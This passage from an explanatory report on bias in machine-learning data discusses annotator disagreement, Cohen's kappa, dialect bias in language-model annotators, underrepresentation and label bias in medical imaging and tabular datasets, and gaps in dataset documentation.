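A dataset can instead keep every rater's answer. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. In the other, raters in India and the United States gave 60 to 70 ratings to each of 990 conversations. The dataset includes every rating with the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity, so researchers can recalculate the labels for any group or voting rule.

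Developers can train a classifier to predict the shares of annotators who chose each label, and score it by how close its predictions are to the observed shares. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes one such score, the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares. Suppose 60% of annotators mark a comment toxic and 40% do not. A classifier that predicts 90% and 10% has a distance of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and one that predicts 55% and 45% has a distance of 0.1. Both classifiers are correct if scored against the majority label. Developers can also train a model to predict each annotator's answer separately, with most of the network shared across annotators. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), models of this kind matched or outperformed models trained on majority labels in seven subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026)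 reduces the resources this takes by first clustering annotators who tend to agree.

A platform must still either delete a comment or leave it up, and a prediction that 40% of people would object doesn't settle which. It does let the platform state a rule, for example that the views of the people a comment targets count for more. But the predicted percentages describe the annotators, who may be quite unlike the platform's users. Some disagreement among annotators is also noise. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 raters for signs of poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, and they say that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more research.

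### Cohen's kappa

Developers often report how well their annotators agreed as evidence that the labels are good. Raw agreement is misleading because two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 comments as follows.

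| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not toxic | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of 100 comments, so the observed agreement p₀ is 0.80. Each marks 30% of comments toxic. If they did so independently, both would choose "toxic" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and "not toxic" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which is usually described as moderate. Variants such as Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha handle more than two annotators.

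The formula for kappa does not use the correct labels. Kappa would still be 0.52 if 15 of the 20 comments that both annotators marked toxic were harmless comments in African American English. If the annotators then discussed the 20 comments on which they differed and agreed on all of them, kappa would rise to 1, but the 15 labels would still be wrong. A manager could also raise kappa by dismissing annotators who often disagree with the rest, but those annotators might be the only ones who speak the dialect.

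Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the annotators agreed on 5 toxic and 75 harmless comments and split the other 20 evenly, raw agreement would again be 80%, but kappa would be only 0.22. A lower kappa for comments about one group may therefore mean only that fewer of those comments are toxic.

### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of the labelling because they are cheap. Hakimi's team paid $316 for 3,800 human labels and about $34 for GPT-5.2 to label the whole pool of 25,974 comments, including the cost of filtering out irrelevant ones beforehand. Classifiers trained on the model's labels did better on a test set labelled by people than those trained on the human labels. They had more than six times as many training examples, so the result doesn't show that each model label was better than a human one, but a developer with a fixed budget has to make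 the same choice between fewer human labels and more model labels.

Models can also be good at estimating what a group thinks on average. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, for example, would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with the views of at least 50 women. One model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers. Averages of so few answers are imprecise. If half of all women find a comment toxic, the average of four yes-or-no answers is typically off by 25 percentage points. But many datasets use only three to five annotators per item, so a model can estimate the group's view about as well as they do.

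The advantage shrinks for smaller and more specific groups. On DICES, the tested model's error grew as the group became narrower, and it was generally larger for less common ethnic groups. People were significantly better than most of the models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's views of each comment differed. A developer who uses a model because the right annotators are hard to recruit may be using it for the groups on which it is least accurate.

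Models that assign labels can be biased too. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote short texts with the same content in standard American English and African American English, and had 19 models label them. Eighteen of the models marked the African American English versions as toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average across all 19. All 19 were more likely to label the writer as angry. The dialect experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, but models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China showed similar bias, so switching supplier is unlikely to solve the problem.

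Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, separated a general tendency to flag comments from a bias about particular groups. They used a dataset in which people had answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence, and put the same questions to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In simplified notation, their statistical model is

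log odds of the more hateful answer = h − d − s − t − g,

where the odds compare two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Here h is how hateful the comment is, d is how extreme the question is, s is how high the annotator sets the bar in general, and t is the step between the two answers. The last term, g, is how much higher the annotator sets the bar for comments about one particular group. An even-handed annotator would have g = 0 for every group.

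All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. Nine models and 14 target groups gave 126 values of g, of which 82 differed significantly from zero. Every model had a lower threshold for flagging comments about Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. The more capable models generally flagged comments about Black people less readily than their overall strictness would predict, while the less capable ones flagged them more readily. The models also agreed well with one another on some questions where their answers did not form a sensible scale. On the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, although the steps between "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree" were in the wrong order.

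People and models make different kinds of labelling errors. Sachdeva and Boudol found that models took questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide more literally than people did, but applied the general label "hate speech" more broadly. In the TikTok study, one of the four combinations of model and instructions had about the same balance of false alarms and misses as people. The others marked too many comments about border control and economic competition as hostile. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, told models to answer as members of particular groups and found that their biases still differed significantly from those of real annotators. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) found that small changes in the instructions strongly affected the labels 17 models assigned.

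The errors also add up differently. Amin and colleagues write the expected squared error of an average of k estimates as

bias² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V / k,

where V is how much single estimates vary and ρ is how strongly their errors are correlated. More estimates reduce only the last term. People vary a lot, so the first few extra annotators help considerably. A model gives nearly the same answer each time, so asking it ten times leaves its bias almost untouched. If one model labels a whole dataset, every label shares that bias.

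### Relabelling a sample

The most direct test is to have someone else relabel a sample without seeing the original labels, which might sway them. Hakimi and colleagues gave 120 comments from their test set to an independent expert. The expert agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them (kappa = 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the original annotators had been unanimous. This is good evidence that the annotators were not careless, but weaker evidence about bias, because an expert may share their assumptions.

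A tester looking for bias should draw equal samples from each group, choose relabellers who know the group's language, and count the corrections in each direction. Suppose the relabellers reject the label "toxic" for 30 of 100 comments in African American English and 10 of 100 in standard English. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 comments from each group, the margin would be about 24 points, and the same difference could be due to chance. The sample also has to include comments originally marked "not toxic", or the tester won't find toxic comments that the annotators missed. Automatic methods of detecting label errors can suggest more items to check, but estimating how common the errors are still requires a random sample.

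Disagreement between labelers isn't enough to determine who is right. The safety experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of the 350 DICES conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. The experts help write the company's safety guidelines, so they may have noticed dangers the crowd missed, or they may have applied a stricter policy than the public would want.

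### Comparing groups of annotators

If the dataset records who assigned each label, a tester can measure agreement separately for each annotator group. One way is to compare each annotator's labels with the majority vote of the other annotators, then average the results by group. If a group's members agree well with each other but poorly with the majority, they probably share a view that the final labels leave out. If they disagree with each other as much as with the majority, the cause may be a confusing guideline or careless work. The results can depend on how agreement is measured. In DICES, White raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did on two of three measures, and Latino raters did on the third.

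The tester should also break down the labels by both the annotator's group and the group the comment is about or comes from. Annotators might agree on most comments and differ only on those in one dialect, which an overall average would hide. Given what Sap's team found about beliefs, annotators' answers to a few questions about free speech or "correct" English may explain more of the differences in labels than demographic categories do, if annotators are willing to answer.

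### Changing only the group cue

A tester can also take an item, change only the cue to a person's group, and see whether the label changes. With human annotators, different people should see the two versions, since anyone who saw both would guess the purpose. With a model, the tester can run both versions many times and calculate the average difference within pairs, as Törnberg did. The tester must assume that both versions deserve the same label, but doesn't need to know which label is correct. For that reason, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues chose this method for *Lost in Moderation* (2025), their 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services. They swapped group names in neutral sentences, so errors in the labels of existing test sets could not affect the result.

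Ordinary quality checks are unlikely to find such effects. If a developer compares a model's labels with human labels on 100 comments, 10 of them in African American English, the average toxicity gap that Törnberg measured would change only about one label.

The result of a bias test depends on which cue the tester changes. When Törnberg put different first names into otherwise identical biographies, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more employable than people with typically White names, by 3 percentage points on average. When he changed the dialect instead, all 19 rated the African American English versions as less employable, by about 30 points. A tester who changed only the names would have concluded that the models favoured Black applicants.

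How the text is presented also affects bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models showed more bias against African American English when they saw both dialect versions of a tweet together than when they rated each separately. Naming the dialect increased the bias further, whereas it had made Sap's human annotators more lenient. A remedy that works on people therefore needs a separate test on models, in the format the developer will use for the real labels.

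Finally, the two versions must mean the same thing. Kim and colleagues had a second model translate their dialect requests back into standard English, and checked that the meaning and toxicity had barely changed. To test whether the filters were reacting to unusual spelling in general, they also added random typing errors to the standard English requests until these differed from the originals, on a numerical measure of similarity, as much as the dialect versions did. These errors did not reproduce the effect of dialect, so the filters were responding to features of the dialects themselves.

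## How does the choice of training examples create bias?

Even with a sensible target and careful annotators, a dataset leaves out some cases, and often nobody plans which ones. A company uses the applications in its files, and a hospital uses the scans it has stored. Such a collection may have too few people from some group, consist of unfair past decisions, or contain accidental clues to the label that a classifier can use in place of the real evidence.

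### Groups with few examples

A learning algorithm reduces the average error over all training examples. If a share q of the examples comes from group A and the rest from group B, then

average error = q × (error on A) + (1 − q) × (error on B).

With q = 0.95, a change that lowers the error on A by 1 percentage point reduces the average error even if it raises the error on B by 18 points. This conflict arises only if the groups need different rules, since otherwise what the model learns from A also applies to B. Even a model flexible enough to fit both groups can still do worse on a small group, because it can't reliably learn what is specific to that group from a few examples.

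*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on underrepresentation. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays from a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset, and repeated the work on a second dataset, CheXpert. They varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, while keeping the total number of images and the number showing each disease the same. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it.

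Classifiers trained only on images of men did worse on women than classifiers trained only on images of women, and vice versa. When one sex made up 25% of the training set, average performance on that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. A balanced set did about as well for each sex as a set made up entirely of that sex, so replacing half of the men's images with women's did not detectably reduce performance on men.

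Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) re-examined both datasets in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, using one image per patient because a few patients had more than a hundred. The share of women in the training data affected results for some diseases but didn't explain every gap. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, classifiers tested on NIH images did better on men even when every training image was of a woman. On CheXpert they did better on women. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of each image, to test whether breast tissue was obscuring the lungs, did not close the gap. An anatomical cause should also have favoured the same sex in both datasets.

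Skin lesion classifiers also showed a lopsided pattern. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained networks on seven mixes of men and women and tested them on equal numbers of each. The standard network did better on men when 75% or more of the training images were of men. It did about equally well on both sexes when 75% or 95% were of women, and better on women only when all were of women. So 5% men, or about 180 of some 3,500 training images, was enough to remove the men's disadvantage, but 25% women was not enough to remove the women's. The team trained only five versions on each mix and ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be noise.

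For age, by contrast, the networks were always most accurate for the youngest patients, even when 35% of the training images came from people over 80 and only 5% from people aged 50 or under. Some groups remain harder to classify even when the training data includes more examples of them.

### When a group's share matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict whether a group's share of the training data will affect a model's accuracy on that group. They used four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and toxic comments. For each way of dividing a dataset into two groups, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on each of 11 training sets of the same size, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. Changing the share of X-rays from older patients did not affect the model's accuracy on those patients'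 X-rays. The model was almost 10% less accurate on skin images from one source if it had trained on none from that source.

Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would gain from a larger share of the training data. Groups that were rare in the original data, groups on which the model performed badly, and groups with a very uneven split between classes did not reliably gain.

The distance the model already placed between groups predicted how much changing their shares of the training data affected accuracy. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and the last layer classifies the input from those numbers. In the digit experiment, where the task was to separate odd from even numbers, red and green digits had similar representations, and changing their shares had little effect. Digits below five and digits above it had different representations,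 and accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share shrank.

Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on the effect. Take only cases with the same label, and let ε be the largest possible difference between the shares of the two groups whose representations fall in any given region. If two classifiers use the same representations and differ only in the mix on which their last layers trained, then

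change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy,

where both changes are absolute values. If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy stays the same, no choice of mix can move either group's accuracy by more than 6 percentage points. The theorem doesn't imply the converse, that widely separated groups must be sensitive to the mix, but in the experiments they generally were. The effects were up to ten times larger when the team retrained the whole network or trained it from scratch.

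In two large pretrained X-ray models, balancing the additional training data by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised the groups' accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race did little. The effect of the training data also depends on the kind of model. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022), a study of brain scans, the mix of sexes in the training data had no significant effect on a logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight per feature, but did affect a neural network.

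These results also depend on how researchers define the groups. Alloula and colleagues point out that a model may be insensitive to the shares of white and non-white people in the training data but still be sensitive to the share of a particular ethnic group within "non-white".

### Past decisions as examples

Employers and public agencies often train classifiers on their own earlier decisions, as the British medical school did in the 1980s. The most famous later case is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project, based on interviews with five people familiar with it. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The models rated applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the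 ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017, both because of the bias and because the tool often recommended unqualified people. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

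A shortage of women does not by itself make "women's" a bad sign, although people often cite this case as an example of underrepresentation. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied and the company hired 10% of each. The word would then not help predict who was hired. If the company hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, the word would predict rejection, and adding more résumés with the same pattern of decisions would make the association clearer. A shortage of women could be enough if the models instead learned what a typical past employee's résumé looked like, because "women's" would rarely appear in those résumés. Dastin does not report which label the models learned, so the cause could be the shortage of women, the hiring decisions, or both.

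According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city trained a model on past investigations to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. None of the model's 15 features stated a person's gender or ethnic background, but in a trial on recent applications it was 30% more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. The city's caseworkers had been less likely to wrongly investigate people with a non-Dutch nationality, so the model did not simply copy the bias of the process it was meant to replace. Its training data held only applications that someone had chosen to investigate, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

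Those cases also made problems look more common than they were. More than half carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. If half of the training examples are positive and the scores are accurate for them, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27 that an application deserves investigation. Suppose that only 7% of real applications deserve investigation, and that the two kinds of application otherwise look the same as in training. Multiplying the odds by 0.07 / 0.93 then gives 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. A developer can correct for this by raising the cut-off.

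The city tried to correct the bias by changing the weights of the training examples. It gave less weight to investigation-worthy applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more weight to their other applications. This removed most of the gap on the trial data. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the new model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city abandoned the project that November.

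### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, doctors often treat pneumothorax by putting a tube, or chest drain, between the ribs, so X-rays taken after treatment show both the disease and the drain. A classifier can then score well by detecting drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found this pattern in both NIH and CheXpert, where models did worse on patients who had the disease but no drain and on patients who had a drain but not the disease. A diagnosis would be most useful for the patients without drains, because nobody has treated them yet.

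A shortcut can create a gap between groups even when the disease looks the same in both. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 50% of those without. If 60% of the men with the disease have drains in their images, the true positive rate for men is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If 30% of the women with the disease do, the rate for women is 0.62. Adding more images of women in the same proportions would leave the shortcut in place.

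A classifier can use group membership as a shortcut. If most of the sick people in a dataset are men, signs that a body is male help predict the disease label. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* tested this on one type of medical scan by training classifiers on four versions of the data. In one version, the disease was equally common in both sexes, and in the most extreme, every diseased person was male. A dataset like the most extreme version could teach a classifier to label women as healthy even if it contained as many women as men.

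Shortcuts usually come from how people collected the data. *Machine learning for medical imaging* gives the example of a population study, whose participants differ from the patients whom doctors refer to hospital. Testing a classifier on data from another source can expose shortcuts, because its accuracy falls when the accidental clue is missing or is no longer associated with the label.

### Removing people compared with flipping labels

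Ceccon and colleagues compared underrepresentation with label bias on five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group, or flipped the same shares of its favourable labels. They trained on each version ten times and left the test samples unaltered.

The table shows the average gap in true positive rate (the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's). The tabular results are for logistic regression. The last column shows the strength of the proxy features, measured as the AUC of a separate classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the other features. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that those features contain no information about the protected attribute.

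| Dataset (attribute) | Unaltered | 80% removed | All removed | 20% flipped | All flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (marital status) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas (race) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (ethnicity) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (ethnicity) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
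| German credit (age) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH X-rays (gender) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images (skin type) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing 80% of the group from the training data had no significant effect on the gap in any dataset. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two, Adult (gender) and NIH. On Adult, flipping a fifth of women's favourable labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman. Women make up 32% of that dataset and about 11% of them have the favourable label, so those flips changed only 0.7% of the training labels.

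For marital status, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data narrowed the gap. The true positive rate for unmarried and divorced people rose from 0.29 to 0.37. A likely reason is that only 7% of them earn more than $50,000, against 45% of married people. Without them, the model has less chance to learn that the features typical of unmarried people go with low incomes.

The amounts of the two kinds of damage aren't equivalent, so we can't conclude from the table that one kind is always worse. Removing examples takes away information, while flipping labels adds false information that is all biased in the same direction. Changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones also tends to lower the true positive rate directly. Still, real organisations can make both mistakes, and a small number of consistently wrong labels is easy to overlook.

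### How proxy features change the effect

Removing the protected attribute from the inputs, as Ceccon and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this damage, because other features can reveal the attribute. Suppose a share p of both the men and the women with certain features are suitable, and someone relabels a share f of the suitable women as unsuitable. If other features reveal who is a woman, the model learns a probability of p × (1 − f) for women and p for men. With f = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, it rejects women whose true probability is below 0.625 but accepts men whose true probability is at least 0.5.

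If the features reveal nothing about gender, the model must treat men and women with the same features alike. When women make up a share w of the suitable applicants, it learns p × (1 − w × f) for everybody. With w = 0.4 and f = 0.2, that is 0.92p, so the bar rises to only about 0.54 for both men and women.

Compas, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, has weak proxies and shows how misleading the gap can be in this situation. When the team flipped all of the Black defendants' favourable labels, the true positive rate fell from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants. The gap between the groups narrowed from 0.17 to 0.15, which looks like a slight improvement. A support vector classifier, another type of model, found almost no true positives in either group, so its gap was zero.

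Ceccon and colleagues also removed the strongest proxies one at a time and found that flipped labels then had less effect on the gap. Removing proxies can make a classifier fairer, but the gap can also stay small because both groups get poor results, as with Compas. Testers need to look at each group's rate as well as the difference.

Label bias can make it harmful to include a group. In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the favourable labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out entirely gave a smaller average gap than including it. Most of this evidence is weak, because the differences were small or varied greatly between runs. It is clearest for marital status, where leaving the group out reduced the gap by 0.13, but doing so also reduced the gap by 0.07 when the labels were unaltered. These results are a good reason to check a group's labels before adding more of its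 members, but not to assume that adding them will do harm.

### Why the results differ

Larrazabal's and Ceccon's teams both used the NIH X-rays, and their results are closer than their conclusions suggest. When Ceccon's team removed all the women from the training set, the true positive rate fell from 0.44 to 0.39 for women and only from 0.46 to 0.45 for men. Larrazabal's team would have predicted the larger drop for women. But Larrazabal's team replaced the missing women with men and measured how well the scores ranked patients, while Ceccon's team let the training set shrink and counted the patients found at a single threshold. Larrazabal's team also used 20 random splits, so it could detect smaller effects.

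Underrepresentation should do the most harm when features relate to the label differently in different groups. Schooling, age and disability probably predict employment similarly across ethnic groups, which would explain why the gap in Folktables, an employment task, stayed at 0.05 whichever group was missing. Men's and women's chest X-rays look different, so a classifier trained on one sex has more to learn about the other. Alloula's experiments suggest that developers may need fewer new examples of each group if they start from a model already trained on both.

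The size of the shortage also matters. Removing 80% of the women from Adult still leaves more than 2,000, about 9% of the training set. That is plenty for a logistic regression, and most of the harm came from losing the rest. It may not be enough for a network learning to recognize a rare disease from images. A percentage alone is therefore a poor guide, since 5% of a million people is a much larger sample than 30% of a hundred.

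Finally, the test labels may be wrong. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports, and it could label "no change from previous" as "no finding" even if the patient was still ill. Weng and colleagues found signs of many such errors. They also trained pneumothorax classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the other. Whichever dataset they trained on, a large gap between men and women appeared only in tests on NIH, so at least part of that gap comes from the test data. Comparisons between training mixes are more reliable than the size of any one gap, because the same test errors affect every mix.

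### When the test labels share the bias

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, measured how much biased test labels can distort a measured gap between groups. In segmentation, a model decides whether each pixel belongs to an object, so the label is an outline. The team used 30,000 images of faces, left the men's outlines unchanged and shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women. They scored each prediction by dividing the area it shared with the label by the total area the two covered.

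When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, the model scored 11.4 points higher on men than on women against the altered labels, but only 5.5 points higher against the original outlines. When three-quarters were shrunk, the gap fell to 10.0 points against the altered labels but rose to 17.0 against the originals. A developer relying on the altered labels would have thought that fairness was improving. A plausible explanation is that once most of the women's outlines were too small, the model learned to draw them too small, and so agreed better with the faulty test labels.

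The biased labels also moved the model's average representations of men and women further apart, from a distance of 7.5 to 19.0 as the share of altered outlines rose from zero to 100%. This complicates the use of Alloula's measure. Groups may be far apart because they look different, in which case more examples could help, or because their labels are biased, in which case more examples with the same labels could make things worse.

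Parikh and colleagues tried to find the faulty labels without using the original labels. They trained models on part of the data and counted the pixels in the rest where a confident prediction contradicted the label. When half of the women's outlines were too small, the method flagged 15.0% of the pixels in and around their outlines as suspect, against about 3% for men. The signal weakened when all the women's outlines were wrong, because the models had learned the error. In a set of skin images, the method flagged 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the team altered anything. The gap could mean that the labels for darker skin were worse or that the images were harder.

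Standard methods for making models fairer helped little on the faces. The team did better by training the model to recognise the two styles of outline and then having it draw everyone in the men's style. This cut the real gap from 5.5 points to 0.5 when half of the women's outlines were altered, and from 21.0 to about 9 when all of them were. The method needs a group with sound labels, and if all the groups have biased labels, it may reproduce the bias.

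### Limits of deliberately damaged data

Faults in real datasets are usually less random than the ones researchers inject. Ceccon and colleagues removed people at random, so the 20% who remained were still typical of their group. A real dataset might be missing mainly the women who work part-time or the patients who can't afford a doctor, and the remaining members would then not represent the missing ones well. The team also picked at random which labels to flip. Annotators and managers are more likely to misjudge particular kinds of people, such as speakers of a dialect, and a model can learn that pattern even if its features reveal little about the group as a whole.

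The experiments cover two groups at a time, a few benchmarks and mostly simple models. Parikh and colleagues also acknowledge that their altered outlines represent only some of the mistakes annotators make.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as "a blanket justification to neglect inclusion efforts". They recommend that developers with only a few well-labelled examples from a disadvantaged group prioritise using them for testing over training. Small test sets give imprecise estimates. If a test set contains 50 suitable women and the classifier accepts half of them, the 95% margin of error on their true positive rate is about 14 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gaps the team found in unaltered data. With 500 such women, it is about 4 points.

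## How do data and labelling choices make a classifier opaque?

Suppose a recruitment classifier adds two points for each year of experience and three for a degree, and recommends anyone with at least ten points. Every rejected applicant can check the sum. But the developers fitted those points to past examples that someone had labelled "suitable" or "not suitable". If nobody recorded who assigned the labels or what they meant by "suitable", nobody can tell what a score of ten is evidence of, even by inspecting the formula. Sullivan calls this external opacity.

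Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, describe a case in which the source of the examples mattered more than the workings of the model. In 2016, two researchers claimed that their classifier could tell criminals from other people by their faces. Critics noticed that the criminals' photographs were mugshots and the others came from professional profiles. People usually smile in profile pictures but not in mugshots, so the critics argued that the classifier was detecting smiles. A tool that highlights the parts of an image a model relies on might have pointed to the mouth, but that would not have shown whether the classifier was detecting smiles or criminality. The critics could make their argument because they knew where the photographs came from.

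In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, an earlier paper from the same group, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019) describe training data as "black-boxed" when the people who work with it take it for granted. The data may be public, but nobody questions the labels. People may also fill gaps in the record with guesses. The 2021 paper says that Amazon's recruiting tool learned from résumés labelled by whether the company had hired the applicant, but its source, Dastin's article, doesn't report the labels.

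### What researchers report about their labels

Geiger and colleagues checked 164 papers on classifying tweets for the 2019 study, and 74 of those used new labels made by people. The 2021 follow-up sampled 200 papers from many disciplines, of which 45 used new human labels. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract similar details from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. Those papers contained 2,667 labelling tasks. The table shows how often researchers reported each detail.

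| | Tweet papers (74) | Papers across disciplines (45) | Language technology tasks (2,667) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the annotators were, or how researchers recruited them | 76% | 58% | 90% |
| What instructions the annotators had | 53% | 51% | 34% |
| How the annotators were trained | 15% | 16% | 19% |

The columns don't show a trend over time, because the samples and definitions differ. For instance, the 34% counts only tasks whose guidelines the researchers released, while the other two figures on that row count any information about instructions. In each of Geiger's samples, only 11% of the papers linked to the labelled data.

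When a paper doesn't mention a step, readers can't tell whether the project skipped it or just didn't report it. Of the 45 papers across disciplines, 31 did not report whether more than one person had labelled any item. Only six reported that several people had labelled every item, which makes it possible to measure annotator agreement across the dataset.

The figures from Kunilovskaya and colleagues are approximate. Their model agreed with expert readers about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.61 and 0.59 respectively on Krippendorff's alpha). They found papers by searching for terms such as "manual annotation", which favours researchers who write more about their labelling, so the true rates may be lower. Papers on subjects such as hate speech and bias, where an annotator's background matters most, did not systematically report more about their labelling than others.

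In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist of questions for researchers about their data and annotation. Reporting had already been improving, and it improved more slowly afterwards. There is no sign that the checklist had a large effect, though it may have helped, since nobody knows what would have happened without it.

Scientific journals also publish "data papers" to describe datasets, yet *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) found that about 41% of the data papers with an annotation process mentioned no method of validating the labels.

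### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

Researchers have designed several standard forms for recording where a dataset came from. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data the same year, and researchers at Google later developed data cards. The table gives some of the questions on each form.

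| Format | Questions about examples | Questions about labels |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Is the dataset a sample, and of what? Which groups does it identify, and what are their shares? | How did the team label the data? Who did the work, and how were they paid? Did the team keep the raw data? |
| Data statement | Why did the team choose these texts? Which dialects do they contain? Who wrote or spoke them? | What are the annotators' ages, genders, ethnicities and native languages? What relevant training do they have? |
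| Data card | Where did the examples come from? How did the team select and filter them? | Did people or software assign the labels? What instructions did annotators follow? |

Users of the tweets that Sap's team studied could have learned from a data statement that few of the annotators were likely to know African American English. They might not have learned this from a datasheet, because its questions about the people who did the work are more about their role and pay than their language.

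People often leave out the parts of these forms that a tester most needs. Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, suggests sections for a "dataset card". *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 68% of cards had some content in the section describing the dataset, but only 17% had any in the section on how it was created. Only 12% identified the annotators, and 18% identified who produced the source data.

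Yang and Liang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed 7,433 of these cards. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or owners of popular datasets may have more time to write it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite a study of 32,111 pages of model documentation on the site, which found that only 44.2% of models had a card.

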